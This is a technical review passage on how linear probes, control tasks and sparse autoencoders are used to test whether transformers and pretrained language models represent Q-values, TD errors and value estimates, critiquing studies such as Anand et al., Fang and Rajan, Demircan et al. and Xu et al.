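Probing an untrained network with the same architecture shows how much a probe can extract before the network has learned anything, which is sometimes nearly as much as after training. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that builds molecules step by step and a copy with random weights. For drug-likeness, the main property of interest, the probe scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on the untrained copy. Training raised no property's score by more than 0.036.

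Linear probes on random networks do well because the networks compute many different nonlinear functions of their input, which a regression can combine to approximate almost any smooth target. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) demonstrated this in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* by passing two hidden numbers through 256 random cosine functions and then an untrained network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered the two numbers almost perfectly. Q-values are harder to recover because they depend on a long history, but any architecture that accumulates traces of past steps makes this easier.

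An untrained network is still a weak control, because any training changes what the activations contain. A better control for Q-learning, suggested by the second transformer of Akyürek and colleagues, would be the same architecture trained on the same histories to imitate a myopic learner. One could then probe it for the values of a learner with γ = 0.9. The probe is unlikely to score zero. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes experiments in which probes learned to predict a linguistic property from a model whose training task gave it no reason to represent that property. The evidence for bootstrapping would therefore be the difference in probe scores between the network under study and this control.

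A probe for Q-values can also succeed by picking up the network's preferences among actions. A transformer trained to predict a Q-learner's best action assigns a score to each action, and these scores probably correlate with the Q-values even if the network computes the scores without using Q-values. A probe near the output may pick up little more than these scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested for this in a language model that had to recall which of several items in its prompt belonged together. They fitted one decoder to the final hidden state and another to the model's scores for the candidate answers. Late in training, on questions the model got wrong, the hidden-state decoder had no detectable advantage. Comparing a Q-value probe fitted to the hidden state with one fitted to the action scores would show whether the hidden-state probe adds anything to the behavioural evidence.

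### Random labels

A probe can also succeed because of its own capacity to learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that predicted words' parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kinds of probes to predict it. Since these labels had no linguistic meaning, a probe could learn them only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random labels.

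| Probe | Accuracy on real labels | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The MLP was barely better on the real task but much better at memorising, which is a strong argument for linear probes. Linear probes had nearly the same accuracy on ELMo's second layer as on an untrained network, but different selectivity. They scored 96.6% on ELMo, with a selectivity of 31.4, and 96.3% on the untrained network, with a selectivity of 20.6. The probes on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

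For reinforcement learning, the equivalent is to assign a random number to each state-action pair and keep it fixed across tasks. With eight states and four actions, a linear probe that can read the state and the action separately, but not the pair, will on average explain about a third of the variance in these numbers. A higher score means the probe can look up individual pairs.

Memorising combinations is less of a danger here than it was for words, because Anand and colleagues shuffled the names of states and actions in every episode. Knowing which state the agent is in therefore reveals nothing about its value in a new task. Random labels also don't control for visit counts or time, because they remove those patterns from the target. Swapping Q-tables between episodes at the same step number would be a closer control. The swapped targets rise over time like the real ones, but are unrelated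 to the history in the activations. If a probe still predicts them well, it is relying on time.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks as a rather unnatural comparison, because the best solution to one is a simple lookup table. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when a randomly initialised model replaced the trained one. This accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so it isn't a pure measure of the probe's capacity.

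### Rival values and unfamiliar tasks

A probe can also target the values that another reference learner, such as SARSA, a planner or a myopic learner, would have at each step of the same histories. The learners' values are often so similar that a high raw score is weak evidence for any one of them. If two sets of values have a correlation of 0.95, a linear probe on a network that stores one set perfectly can predict the other with an R² of 0.95² ≈ 0.90.

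A fairer test includes SARSA's values in the baseline. The partial R² is then 0 if the network stores only SARSA's values, because its activations add nothing to the prediction of Q-learning's values, and 1 if it stores Q-learning's values. The test works only if the two algorithms' values differ often enough to leave some variance to explain, so it needs the same kind of carefully chosen histories as the behavioural comparisons.

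Another experiment by Anand and colleagues shows that a probe comparison may not identify the algorithm a transformer uses, even when one candidate clearly wins. They trained a small transformer to predict a yes-or-no outcome from the predictions of four experts, some more reliable than others. One candidate algorithm, weighted majority, keeps a running total of each expert's mistakes. The other, a Bayesian learner, converts each expert's record into log-odds, a nonlinear measure of how much to trust that expert. Anand and colleagues fitted the probes on rounds 5 to 95 of each sequence.

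| Target of the probe | R² on rounds 31–95 | R² on later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes, relative to the other experts | 1.00 | 0.99–1.00 (rounds 201–400) |
| Bayesian log-odds | 0.90 | Negative |

The later rounds showed that the second probe was an approximation that worked only within the range of its training data. When one expert was wrong more than 90% of the time, the transformer learned to predict the opposite of that expert, as the Bayesian learner does and weighted majority cannot. Its accuracy was 82%, compared with 94% for the Bayesian learner and 60% for weighted majority. Both algorithms can use a record of mistakes, so finding one in the activations did not show which algorithm the transformer was closer to. Probes for average rewards and visit counts could likewise fail to distinguish Q-learning from its alternatives.

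The experiment also shows the value of testing a probe outside its training conditions. For Q-learning, one could fit the probe on tasks with ordinary rewards and test it on tasks where all the actions in a state give the same immediate reward and only the next state matters. A probe that relied on immediate rewards would fail there. Kutluozen and colleagues recommend this kind of test, but in their simulation the probes on very wide random networks eventually passed it too.

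They also suggest reversing the regression to measure how much of the variation in the activations the target quantities explain. In their simulation, the reverse R² was 0.99 for a network trained with a penalty on large weights and about 0.2 for a random one, although ordinary probes were almost perfect on both. In the hand-built Q-learning network, each context token contains one column of the Q-table and nothing else, so the reverse R² would be 1. A low score in a trained network would show that its context tokens contain a lot besides Q-values, but it would not rule out Q-learning, because a network can store a Q-table alongside other information.

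### What a failed probe rules out

As the hand-built networks showed, a failed linear probe is evidence only against a linear encoding of the quantity at the probed position. The network may store the quantity nonlinearly, as the transformer in Akyürek et al. seems to have done with its regression weights. It may also run Q-learning with a different learning rate or discount from the reference learner's. Or the probe may have needed more data.

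A more flexible probe can decode information that is stored nonlinearly, but researchers disagree about whether to use one. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) summarises the two positions. Some prefer the simplest probe, so that any success is due to the activations, while others prefer the most powerful one, because a weak probe underestimates the information they contain. When the target is the bootstrapped value, however, an MLP probe that finds the values of the next actions can compute their maximum itself, so its success would no longer suggest that the network had compared them.

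A probe's failure is more informative if the same method is known to work on a network that contains Q-values. The hand-built network of Anand and colleagues can provide this check because its Q-values are known to be present and linearly decodable. Researchers can run the same probing code on it with the same number of episodes, and add noise to its activations to find the weakest signal the probe can detect. If the probe works on this network but fails on a trained one, the trained network probably has no comparable linear Q-table at the tested position.

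Failing to find Q-values with a linear probe would matter more for Anand and colleagues' trained model, which depends on its context tokens for memory, than for a transformer that can attend to its full history. If a well-tested linear probe found no Q-values in the context tokens, the model would have to store them nonlinearly or choose its actions from some other summary of its experience.

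## What probes found in transformers trained to learn in context

Anand and colleagues trained a transformer to imitate a Q-learner. It is a good place to look for Q-values because its few context tokens are its only memory. The training loss covered only the teacher's choice of action, so it didn't directly constrain what those tokens contain. Both published versions of the experiment used linear probes. The earlier version makes the bolder claim about Q-learning, but the later one has much better data.

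### The Bellman update in the first version

In the first version, from May 2026, the network's final hidden state at the update token replaced the context token of the action taken. Anand and colleagues subtracted the old context token from the new one and fitted a linear probe to the difference. The probe recovered the Bellman update, and they concluded that "reward, current value, and bootstrapped value are explicitly represented in the residual stream".

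Decoding the Bellman update does not show that all three of its terms are present, because the update is a single number that many combinations of terms can produce. For the can-collecting robot, a reward of 1, a bootstrapped value of 1.8 and a current value of 0.5 give an update of 0.46, but so would a reward of 2.3 with both values at 0. Showing that all three are present requires a separate probe for each. The first version has one only for the reward, and Anand and colleagues write that the model "loosely encodes" the reward in the change to the context token.

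Decoding the update also doesn't show how the network computed it. Suppose the context tokens store the Q-table as in the hand-built network, with one direction per state. A step changes one entry of one column, so the sum of that column's entries changes by exactly the Bellman update. That sum is linear in the context token, so a linear probe can read the update from the difference between the token before and after the step. Any network that keeps a correct table in linear form would pass this test, however it revised the entry. Decoding the update therefore adds little evidence beyond a successful probe for the table itself.

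The data weaken the result further, because immediate rewards dominated the updates in this version's short episodes. Suppose the teacher, with its learning rate of 0.1, tries an action for the first time, receives a reward of 0.6, and reaches a state whose best entry is 0.06. The Bellman update is

0.1 × (0.6 + 0.9 × 0.06 − 0) = 0.0654

A myopic learner's update would be 0.06. On such steps, a probe could track the Bellman update closely without access to the bootstrapped value. A myopic learner also chose the teacher's action on nearly every step, so training did little to favor bootstrapping.

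Anand and colleagues also reconstructed the teacher's Q-values from the hidden state at the update token and reported a low error for every state. But a probe can easily achieve low error when the values barely vary. For example, an action with a constant reward of 0.6 that leads to no further reward has a Q-value of 0 before the first visit, 0.06 after one and 0.114 after two. A probe that always output 0.057 would never be off by more than 0.057. R² would correct for this because it measures error relative to the variance of the Q-values.

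One of the behavioural tests in the first version suggests that the network bootstrapped poorly. When every reward was either 0 or 1, many actions had the same immediate reward, so the learner had to compare what came after them. The transformer earned notably less reward than Q-learning in these tasks. Anand and colleagues attribute this to such extreme rewards being unlike the training data and to the tasks requiring bootstrapping. The second reason is hard to reconcile with the conclusion they drew from the probe.

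### Q-values and visit counts in the revised version

The later version uses the longer and noisier episodes, in which a myopic learner disagrees with the teacher more often. It also changes the memory so that each step adds a vector to the context token instead of replacing the token. Old information therefore stays unless the network cancels it.

Anand and colleagues used ridge regression to decode the teacher's Q-table from the context tokens. They also decoded the visit counts, with an R² of 0.89, and the part of the Q-values that comes only from bootstrapping, with an R² of 0.62.

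The Q-table result is interesting because predicting the teacher's choices requires only a ranking of the actions within each state, which doesn't determine how valuable that state is compared with others. Q-learning requires that comparison because the Bellman target includes the value of the next state. A context token with values on a common scale across states therefore holds more information than is needed to predict those choices, although a record of average rewards would also provide a common scale.

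The visit counts are harder to explain because Q-learning with a fixed learning rate never uses them. It moves a Q-table entry by 20% of the TD error on every visit. A learner that averages rewards needs counts, and so does a model-based planner, which estimates transition probabilities by dividing the number of times an action led to each state by the number of times it tried the action.

The context tokens have more than enough room for a planner's records. In the largest tasks, with eight states and four actions, a complete table of transition counts has 8 × 4 × 8 = 256 entries, and the total rewards add 32, making 288. Four context tokens of 256 numbers each hold 1,024. If the network stored these 288 numbers and computed values from them when needed, a probe might still partly decode Q-values, because they depend on the same rewards and transitions. Probing for how often each action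 led to each next state would help distinguish planning from Q-learning, because a planner needs those separate counts while a Q-learner needs only the resulting values.

Counts may also be an unintended by-product of how the network writes to its memory. Even so, the actions the teacher tried most in a state tend to be those it valued most, because in many episodes it mostly took the action with the highest Q-value. Given the R² of 0.89 for visit counts, counts could therefore account for a good part of the Q-table result.

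### Why the bootstrapped part is the most telling

The target with an R² of 0.62 is the difference D(s,a) between the Q-values for γ = 0.9 and γ = 0. Subtracting one update rule from the other gives

D(s,a) ← D(s,a) + α[γ max Q(s',a') − D(s,a)]

The reward r cancels, leaving D as a running average of the bootstrapped values that followed the action, with more weight on recent ones. A myopic learner never computes D. In the tasks where all the actions in a state gave the same average reward, D contained all the lasting information about which action was better.

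A second reason to take this result seriously is that the probe for an action reads only that action's context token, but the best action in the next state is often a different one, whose value is in another token. A network that bootstraps then has to carry information from the second token to the first when it writes the first action's value, which a network that only records each action's own rewards does not do.

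The score could still reflect only the general level of rewards in an episode. Anand and colleagues lowered all rewards by 0.5 in one third of the tasks. With γ = 0.9, this lowers every true Q-value by 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, of which 4.5 is in the bootstrapped part. The teacher's estimates don't have time to shift by the full amount, but the bootstrapped part will still differ a lot between the types of task. A myopic learner's memory contains enough information to tell the types apart, because rewards are usually positive in one type and as often negative as positive in another.

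A made-up case shows how much this might matter. Suppose D averages 3 in half of the episodes and 1 in the other half, with a standard deviation of 0.8 within each half. A probe that identifies the half, and knows nothing else, scores

R² = 1 / (1 + 0.64) = 0.61

The actual spread of D may be quite different, so this does not estimate how much the reward level contributed. But an R² of 0.62 is too low to rule out that explanation. Scoring the probe only on tasks with equal rewards in each state, and only on differences between actions in the same state, would remove most of the advantage. A baseline regression on visit counts and average rewards would also help.

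Some of the 0.62 would probably survive, given how the same network behaved on the steps where Q-learning and myopic learning disagree.

### Memory writes that do not shrink

One finding does not fit Q-learning well. When the network chose its own actions greedily for 1,000 steps, the length of its context tokens grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Anand and colleagues attribute this growth to the vectors the network adds, which stay roughly the same length. In Q-learning, the updates should shrink as the estimates improve.

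To see how fast the TD error shrinks, suppose an action always gives a reward of 1 and leads back to the same state. With a discount factor of 0.9, its true value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the current entry is Q, the TD error is 1 + 0.9Q − Q = 1 − 0.1Q, and with α = 0.2 each visit reduces this error by 2%. Starting from Q = 0, the error falls from 1 to 0.36 after 50 visits and 0.08 after 125. A greedy learner that repeats one action in each of eight states visits each state about 125 times in 1,000 steps, so by the end its updates should be less than a tenth of their original size. Noise in the rewards would keep the updates from shrinking to zero, since a reward that is 0.3 too high still moves the estimate by 0.06, but most of the decline should remain.

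A tally would produce constant writes, because a network that adds one unit to a count and the latest reward to a total does not need to write less over time. Such a memory can still yield averages, because the network rescales each context token to a standard length before attending to it. For example, a context token with a total reward of 5 in one direction and a count of 10 in a perpendicular one has a length of 11.2, and dividing by this length gives 0.45 and 0.89. A total of 50 and a count of 100 give the same result, so later layers would receive the average reward rather than the total. If one context token held several states, the rescaling would use their combined length, and the averages would be only approximate.

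Anand and colleagues cite the same rescaling to argue that the growth doesn't affect how the network reads its memory. But the growth does make each new write count for less. After 100 writes of equal length in the same direction, one more adds only 1% to the context token's length. A Q-learner with α = 0.2 gives the latest target a weight of 20% however long it has been learning. This difference fits poorly with a literal Q-learning account, particularly since the network's choices most resembled those of a learner with α = 0.2.

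The part of each write that changes the Q-values could shrink as it should while the write's total length stays the same, because that part may be small. Every write also includes a fixed bias vector, whose length is constant. If the final hidden state passes through a normalisation layer, as it does in GPT-2, the rest of the write will tend to have a similar length each time too.

Researchers could settle this by projecting each write onto the directions the Q-table probe uses and comparing the result with the teacher's Bellman update. The first version's probe on the context change was close to this test, and running the same probe on the revised data would be much more informative, especially late in an episode.

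The attention pattern fits several explanations. In a small chain task with four states and two actions, the update token attended to the reward, the best next action, the selection token and the marker before the next state. Anand and colleagues identify these as the operands of the TD update. But a network that only recorded the reward and the teacher's latest answer would attend to some of the same positions. The best next action also appears in the training input, so the network could look up that action's value without comparing the alternatives at the update token.

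### The controls so far

Anand and colleagues held out episodes, shuffled the names of states and actions, and measured visit counts and the bootstrapped part separately. Their discrete transformer's choices matched the teacher's far less often, so the architecture and training data are not enough to produce good imitation.

Anand and colleagues do not report probing for a Q-table in an untrained network or in one trained to imitate a myopic learner. They also do not report a comparison with the values of SARSA or a planner, or a regression to test what the activations add once visit counts and rewards are known. The myopic imitator seems the most valuable of these checks, because it would accumulate the same visits. They did alter the context tokens to test whether the network uses the information in them, but only in their expert-prediction task.

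### Mazes without a value function

Fang and Rajan got a very different result with transformers that learned to navigate. Each task was a new grid or tree-shaped maze, with its own sensory cues and a reward in one place. The transformer received a record of experience from the maze and, as a query, the agent's current position. It was trained to predict the best action from that position, then tested in mazes it had never seen, with its weights fixed.

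This kind of training doesn't involve a Q-learner. *Transformers as Decision Makers* showed that its ideal result is Thompson sampling. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) examines that prediction for bandits, using a GPT-2-style transformer that receives one token per action and reward and learns to predict a target action. A network trained this way might compute Q-values to help predict that action, but its training target doesn't require them.

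In the mazes, the best action doesn't depend on the discount γ. If the only reward is d steps away, the value of the present position is γ^d, so a route of three steps is better than one of five whether γ is 0.4 or 0.9. Fang and Rajan therefore had no single correct value function to look for, and tried to decode values computed with a range of discounts.

In the tree mazes, the decoding error rose with the discount factor γ. It was lowest at γ = 0.4, but at that setting the values barely differ across most of the maze. The value is 0.4 one step from the reward, 0.06 at three steps, and 0.004 at six. At γ = 0.8, where distant positions still have clearly different values, R² never exceeded 0.53.

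Even 0.53 may overstate how much information about value the network represented. Suppose the entrance to a 15-position maze leads to two corridors, each of these splits in two, and each of those splits again, with the reward at the end of one branch. A probe that could read only one or two yes-or-no facts about each position would achieve the following R² for the value γ^d.

| What the probe can read | γ = 0.4 | γ = 0.8 |
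|---|---|---|
| Whether the position holds the reward | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Whether it is on the path from the entrance to the reward | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.72 |

A network could therefore appear to store values moderately well without storing any. The combined score also falls as the discount rises, the same pattern Fang and Rajan observed. Their mazes differ from this one, so the numbers can't be compared directly.

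In the grids, values based on the straight-line distance to the reward were easier to decode than the true values, which depend on the number of steps. The two differ on diagonals. A reward six squares to the right and one that is three right and three up are both six steps away, so with γ = 0.8 both positions have a true value of 0.26. The straight-line distances are 6 and 4.2, which give values of 0.26 and 0.39. Q-learning on moves between neighbouring squares would produce the true values. The better decoding of the straight-line values suggests that the network represents where things are, and that anything resembling value is a side effect.

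### What the maze networks stored instead

Fang and Rajan traced the strategy to the memory tokens, which hold the record of past experience. As the transformer processes this record, its layers add intermediate results to the tokens. When the query arrives, the network can retrieve these results instead of recomputing them.

In the grids, the strategy has roughly three steps:

1. The network uses the recorded moves to work out how the positions are arranged, and places the memories in a common spatial layout. It does so even though the sensory cues differ from one grid to the next.
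2. It places the query position in the same layout.
3. It compares the query position with that of the reward and moves in the direction that leads there.

If the agent is at column 1, row 3 and the reward is at column 4, row 4, the difference is three columns and one row, so moving right is a good choice. The network doesn't need values for the squares in between. This method works because moving straight toward the reward is reliable in an open grid, but it would fail if a long wall blocked the way.

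Direction is no help in a tree maze, where a reward just behind a wall may be many steps away. The network used a different shortcut:

1. While processing the record, it marks the memories that lie on the path from the entrance to the reward, including which branch to take.
2. It checks whether the query position is on this path.
3. If so, it takes the marked branch. If not, it goes back towards the entrance.

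This rule always gives the shortest route, because a tree has only one path between any two positions and an agent that has strayed from the path to the reward must back out to rejoin it. Suppose the path to the reward is left, left, right. An agent in the right half of the maze retreats to the entrance, then takes those three turns. An agent one turn down a side corridor retreats only to the junction where it left the path.

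Neither strategy is Q-learning. The network doesn't pass a value back from state to state, and it has no estimates that improve gradually over repeated visits. The network can mark the whole path once the record contains the reward and enough of the layout. The strategies also differ from ordinary planning, in which the agent would search possible routes after receiving the query. Fang and Rajan also tested for planning by cutting selected attention connections, and likewise concluded that standard model-based planning does not describe the network well.

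A low R² for value would have been weak evidence by itself, but it is stronger here because Fang and Rajan also found a working alternative that explains both the correct choices and the partial success of the value probes.

### Why the two memories differ

A Q-table also stores intermediate results, so both kinds of network do part of the work in advance and keep the outcome in memory. They keep different results, and the two experiments differ in nearly every respect that could explain why.

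| | Anand and colleagues | Fang and Rajan |
|---|---|---|
| Training target | The action a Q-learner currently prefers | The best action |
| Tasks | Small random tasks with noisy rewards | Grids and tree mazes with one rewarded place |
| Memory | One token per action, revised after every step | Tokens for the recorded experiences |
| Decodable contents | Q-values, visit counts, part of the bootstrapped values | Spatial layout, path to the reward |

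The training target is probably the most important difference. A network trained to imitate a Q-learner has to reproduce its early mistakes. These depend on the learning rate, the discount and the order of events, so the most direct way to predict them is to compute something close to the Q-learner's own table. A network that immediately worked out the true best action would have a higher loss. In the mazes, the target is correct from the start, so any slow, incremental method would lose accuracy.

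The tasks also matter, because grids and trees have enough structure that the network can use something simpler than values, such as a direction or a single marked path. In a random task, the states have no spatial arrangement and rewards may come from many places. The network can't use those shortcuts and has to weigh rewards along different routes, and values are a natural way to do this.

The context tokens used by Anand and colleagues force the network to process one transition at a time, as Q-learning does. Over 200 steps, the four layers run 200 times, and each pass builds on the last. This gives the network the long chain of dependent updates that Q-learning generally requires. The maze network can access its whole record but has only a fixed number of layers to process it, which favours computations that combine many memories in parallel.

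Because the target, tasks and memory all changed together, the comparison can't show which change caused the difference. The most useful next experiment would keep the random tasks and context tokens of Anand and colleagues but train the network on optimal actions instead of the Q-learner's choices. If the bootstrapped part were still decodable after controlling for visit counts and reward levels, the tasks or the memory would be enough to produce it. If it disappeared, the Q-values in the original network would seem more likely to come from imitating a Q-learner.

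## Value and TD-error signals in pretrained language models

A pretrained language model is trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), not to copy a Q-learner, and it receives a reinforcement-learning task only as text in its prompt. If its activations contained Q-values and TD errors, imitation of a teacher would be a much less likely explanation than it was for the transformer of Anand and colleagues.

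Since 2024, researchers have reported several value and TD-error signals in pretrained language models, which can support three different claims. The weakest is that something in the activations predicts whether the model will succeed, though question length can predict this too. A stronger claim is that the model represents a value, meaning an estimate of future reward that changes as its situation changes. The strongest, and the only one that describes Q-learning, is that the model updates stored values by a Bellman rule, so that what follows one visit to a state changes the value the model gives that state on the next visit.

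A chess program with a fixed evaluation function illustrates the difference between holding a value and updating it. Its score for a game may jump after a blunder, but it will score the same position the same way in every future game.

### Llama's choices in a two-step task

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2025), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues looked for signs of Q-learning inside Llama 3 70B, an open, pretrained language model from Meta with 80 layers.

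In the first task, each episode has two choices. Llama first picks left or right, which earns no points and leads to a state called "apple" or "orange". It then picks left or right again and receives points. The prompt records all earlier choices and outcomes in plain English. Llama played 100 runs of 30 episodes, with random choices in the first seven episodes of each run. It earned significantly more points than expected by chance and often found the best route, while the version with 8 billion parameters stayed near chance.

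Demircan and colleagues fitted several simple learners to these choices and scored each by its negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. This is the sum of −log p over all choices, where p is the probability the learner gave to Llama's actual choice. Q-learning scored 2,729, a myopic learner 2,864, and a rule that repeats past choices 5,745, which is worse than guessing.

The gap between Q-learning and the myopic learner is statistically reliable (p = 0.001) but small. The second choice ends the episode, so both learners value it in the same way. They differ only on the first choice, which never earns points, so the myopic learner gives each option 50%. Llama made 2,300 first choices of its own. If the two learners fit the second choices equally well, the gap of 135 means that Q-learning gave Llama's first choices a typical probability of

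0.5 × e^(135/2,300) ≈ 0.53

Learners other than Q-learning would also beat 50%. Demircan and colleagues did not compare Q-learning with SARSA, a planner, or a learner that values each first choice by the average points from the whole episode. As in the earlier task with L and R, well-chosen rewards could distinguish them. Suppose the apple state gave 9 or 0 points and the orange state gave 6 or 5. Soon after the random episodes, Q-learning and the planner would tend to prefer apple, while SARSA and the averaging learner would tend to prefer orange.

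The researchers also tested a "look-up" rule that needs no bootstrapping. It favours the action Llama took in the same state during its best episode so far. Q-learning fitted Llama's choices better than this rule did.

### Finding features with sparse autoencoders

To search the activations, Demircan and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that learn to rewrite an activation vector h as a sum of a few features. Each feature has an encoder vector eᵢ and a constant bᵢ, and its strength is

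zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

The decoder has a direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds up the results to reconstruct h. Training minimises

‖h − reconstruction‖² + β(Σ zᵢ)²

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second, with β = 0.00001, penalises using many strong features at once. The aim is for each feature to correspond to one understandable quantity, even though a single entry of h may mix several.

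An autoencoder feature is a linear readout followed by a ReLU, so it resembles a linear probe that was not fitted to Q-values. The autoencoder is not trained to predict TD errors, so its features, unlike a fitted probe, cannot learn to combine the parts of a TD error just to match that target. However, the researchers search the trained features for the best match, which makes high correlations more likely.

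They trained a separate autoencoder for each layer and each task. For the two-step task, they used 18,000 activation vectors, recorded at the word "pick" just before each choice. Some came from the standard task and others from two variants, one in which the rewards changed partway through and one in which the destinations of the first choices changed. The autoencoders had 16,384 features each, but at most a few dozen were active in any layer.

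### How closely the features follow the TD error

Features that correlated with Q-values, myopic values and TD errors developed gradually over the layers. The best match for the TD error was a feature in layer 34, with a correlation of 0.58, which accounts for about a third of the variance. In plots of individual runs, both the feature and the TD error jumped when the rewards or destinations changed.

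Demircan and colleagues averaged the TD error in this comparison over the last four transitions in the two-step task and over the entire history in the other tasks, because a transformer can draw on many past transitions at once. Averaging removes much of the variation between steps but keeps slow trends. For example, if a slow trend makes up 10% of the variance of the TD error and the rest is independent from step to step, a feature that follows only the trend has a correlation of 0.32 with the single-step error but 0.55 with the average of four. The jumps in individual runs are evidence against a pure time trend, but a feature that tracked how good recent outcomes were could also produce them.

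Averaging also makes Q-learning harder to distinguish from planning. A Q-learner that reuses old transitions at every step can use a new reward to update the values of several earlier states without revisiting them, much as a planner would.

### Predicting a Q-learner and learning a graph

For the second task, Demircan and colleagues trained 50 Q-learners to cross a 5 × 5 grid from a fixed start to a fixed goal. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and every other step gave −1. Llama read one Q-learner's record and predicted that Q-learner's next action. Its predictions improved as the record grew. They were worse when the researchers replaced the rewards with random ones and kept the actions the same, so Llama was using the rewards.

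The features matched the agent's Q-values more closely than they matched myopic values or the values of a Q-learner trained on random rewards. Several had correlations of at least 0.75 with the agent's TD errors. However, Llama's task was to predict another agent, so these features could be part of its model of that agent rather than a learning process of its own. The features might also track visit counts instead of Q-values, because with a reward of −1 on nearly every step, a Q-value that starts at 0 tends to fall each time the agent tries the action.

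On this grid, the look-up rule's predictions were very similar to Llama's. The researchers therefore added a 7 × 7 grid with a random starting position in each episode. The look-up rule stayed at about chance there, while Llama still learned to predict the agent. This rules out simple copying from the best episode, but a planner that had learned the grid's layout would also do well.

The third task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk through 15 words, arranged in three groups of five, in which each word could lead to four others. The best possible accuracy in predicting the next word was therefore 25%, and Llama reached 24.3%. Demircan and colleagues compared its features with the successor representation M, a table of how often the walk should visit each state in the future, with later visits discounted. TD learning can estimate each row of this table with

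M(s,·) ← M(s,·) + α[1_s + γM(s',·) − M(s,·)]

where 1_s is a list of zeros with a 1 in the place for state s. The features correlated more strongly with M (0.62) than with a table of one-step transition probabilities (0.49). They also correlated more strongly with the TD error in brackets (0.60) than with a measure of how surprising each transition was (0.18).

The first comparison shows that Llama represents more than the next step, but it doesn't show how Llama learned to do so. A network could count transitions to estimate T, the table of one-step probabilities, and then compute M = I + γT + γ²T² + … without TD learning. The correlation with the TD error is better evidence for TD learning, but the TD rule here is a form of policy evaluation, not Q-learning.

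### What suppressing the features changed

Demircan and colleagues then set the features that best matched the TD error to 0 while Llama performed each task.

| Task | Features set to 0 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step choices | One, in layer 34 | Fewer points, and choices less like those of Q-learning |
| 5 × 5 grid | Four, in different layers from 40 onwards | Worse predictions of the agent's actions |
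| Graph | One, in layer 64 | Accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9% |

In the first two tasks, suppressing the features least correlated with the TD error had little effect. Multiplying the layer 34 feature by −10 substantially weakened the correlations of later features with Q-values and TD errors. Demircan and colleagues conclude that the features are "causally involved in the computation of TD errors and Q-values".

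The experiments are good evidence that Llama uses these features, which correlations alone could not show, but weaker evidence that the features function as TD errors. A feature that recorded whether recent outcomes were good would also help Llama choose well, and suppressing it would probably distort later value estimates. The control features were a lenient comparison because features unrelated to the TD error may have little to do with the task. Equally active features that track the reward would be a stricter control.

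It is also unclear what setting a feature to 0 means. A TD error can be negative, but a feature that has passed through a ReLU cannot, so 0 might stand for a large negative error instead of no error. In Q-learning, no error leaves the old value unchanged, while a large negative error lowers it. Demircan and colleagues measured whether performance got worse, and either effect could make it worse.

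They repeated most of the analyses on two other open models, Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B. The grid and graph results were much the same. On the two-step task, both models did worse than Llama and the fitted learners described their choices less accurately, but the correlations with Q-values and TD errors were similar. The features can therefore be present in a model that learns the task poorly. This may be because they mostly summarise the rewards in the prompt, which a model could do without using the summary to make good choices. The replications did not include the suppression experiments.

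All three models date from 2024. Studies of newer models have mostly looked for value signals in a different setting, where the model solves a problem and is rewarded only for a correct final answer.

### Signals that predict a correct answer

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so the value of a state is essentially the probability of answering correctly from there.

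Xu and colleagues trained a two-layer network, the value probe, to estimate this probability from a language model's residual stream. They then removed the probe's inputs, starting with those with the smallest weights. The probe worked about as well with 1% of its inputs as with all of them. They call the remaining entries of the residual stream "value neurons", by analogy with brain cells that respond to the value of an option.

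The table gives their results for estimates made before the model has written any of its answer. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen problem the model goes on to solve gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen problem it fails, so guessing gives 0.5. MATH500 is a set of mathematics problems, and ARC is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Value neurons, MATH500 | Question length, MATH500 | Value neurons, ARC | Question length, ARC |
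|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before the answer begins, the value neurons average an AUC of 0.67 and question length averages 0.62, even though Xu and colleagues chose the neuron count that scored best. For the smallest model, question length alone predicts success better on both sets. The early signal is therefore real but modest, and part of it may reflect how hard a question looks. Once the model has finished its answer, the AUC is mostly above 0.8.

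A version of Qwen-2.5-7B with extra reinforcement training solved 75.2% of the problems in MATH500. Its score dropped to 37.0% when Xu and colleagues zeroed the top 1% of value neurons in layer 2, and to 1.2% when they did so in layer 5. Zeroing random neurons changed the score by less than 2 points in either direction.

It is not obvious why a model would need to estimate its chances in order to do mathematics, so a drop to 1.2% suggests that the suppression damaged something more basic, perhaps the ability to write coherent text. This could happen if the suppression removed certain entries of the residual stream that are much larger than the rest. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) describes such outlier dimensions in the last layer of language models, with extreme values on most inputs. Xu and colleagues tested several kinds of unusually large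 or influential components in layer 2. Suppressing the most damaging kind lowered the MATH500 score by 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons. They still list large activations and the stability of the probe as possible confounds, and they thank Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication.

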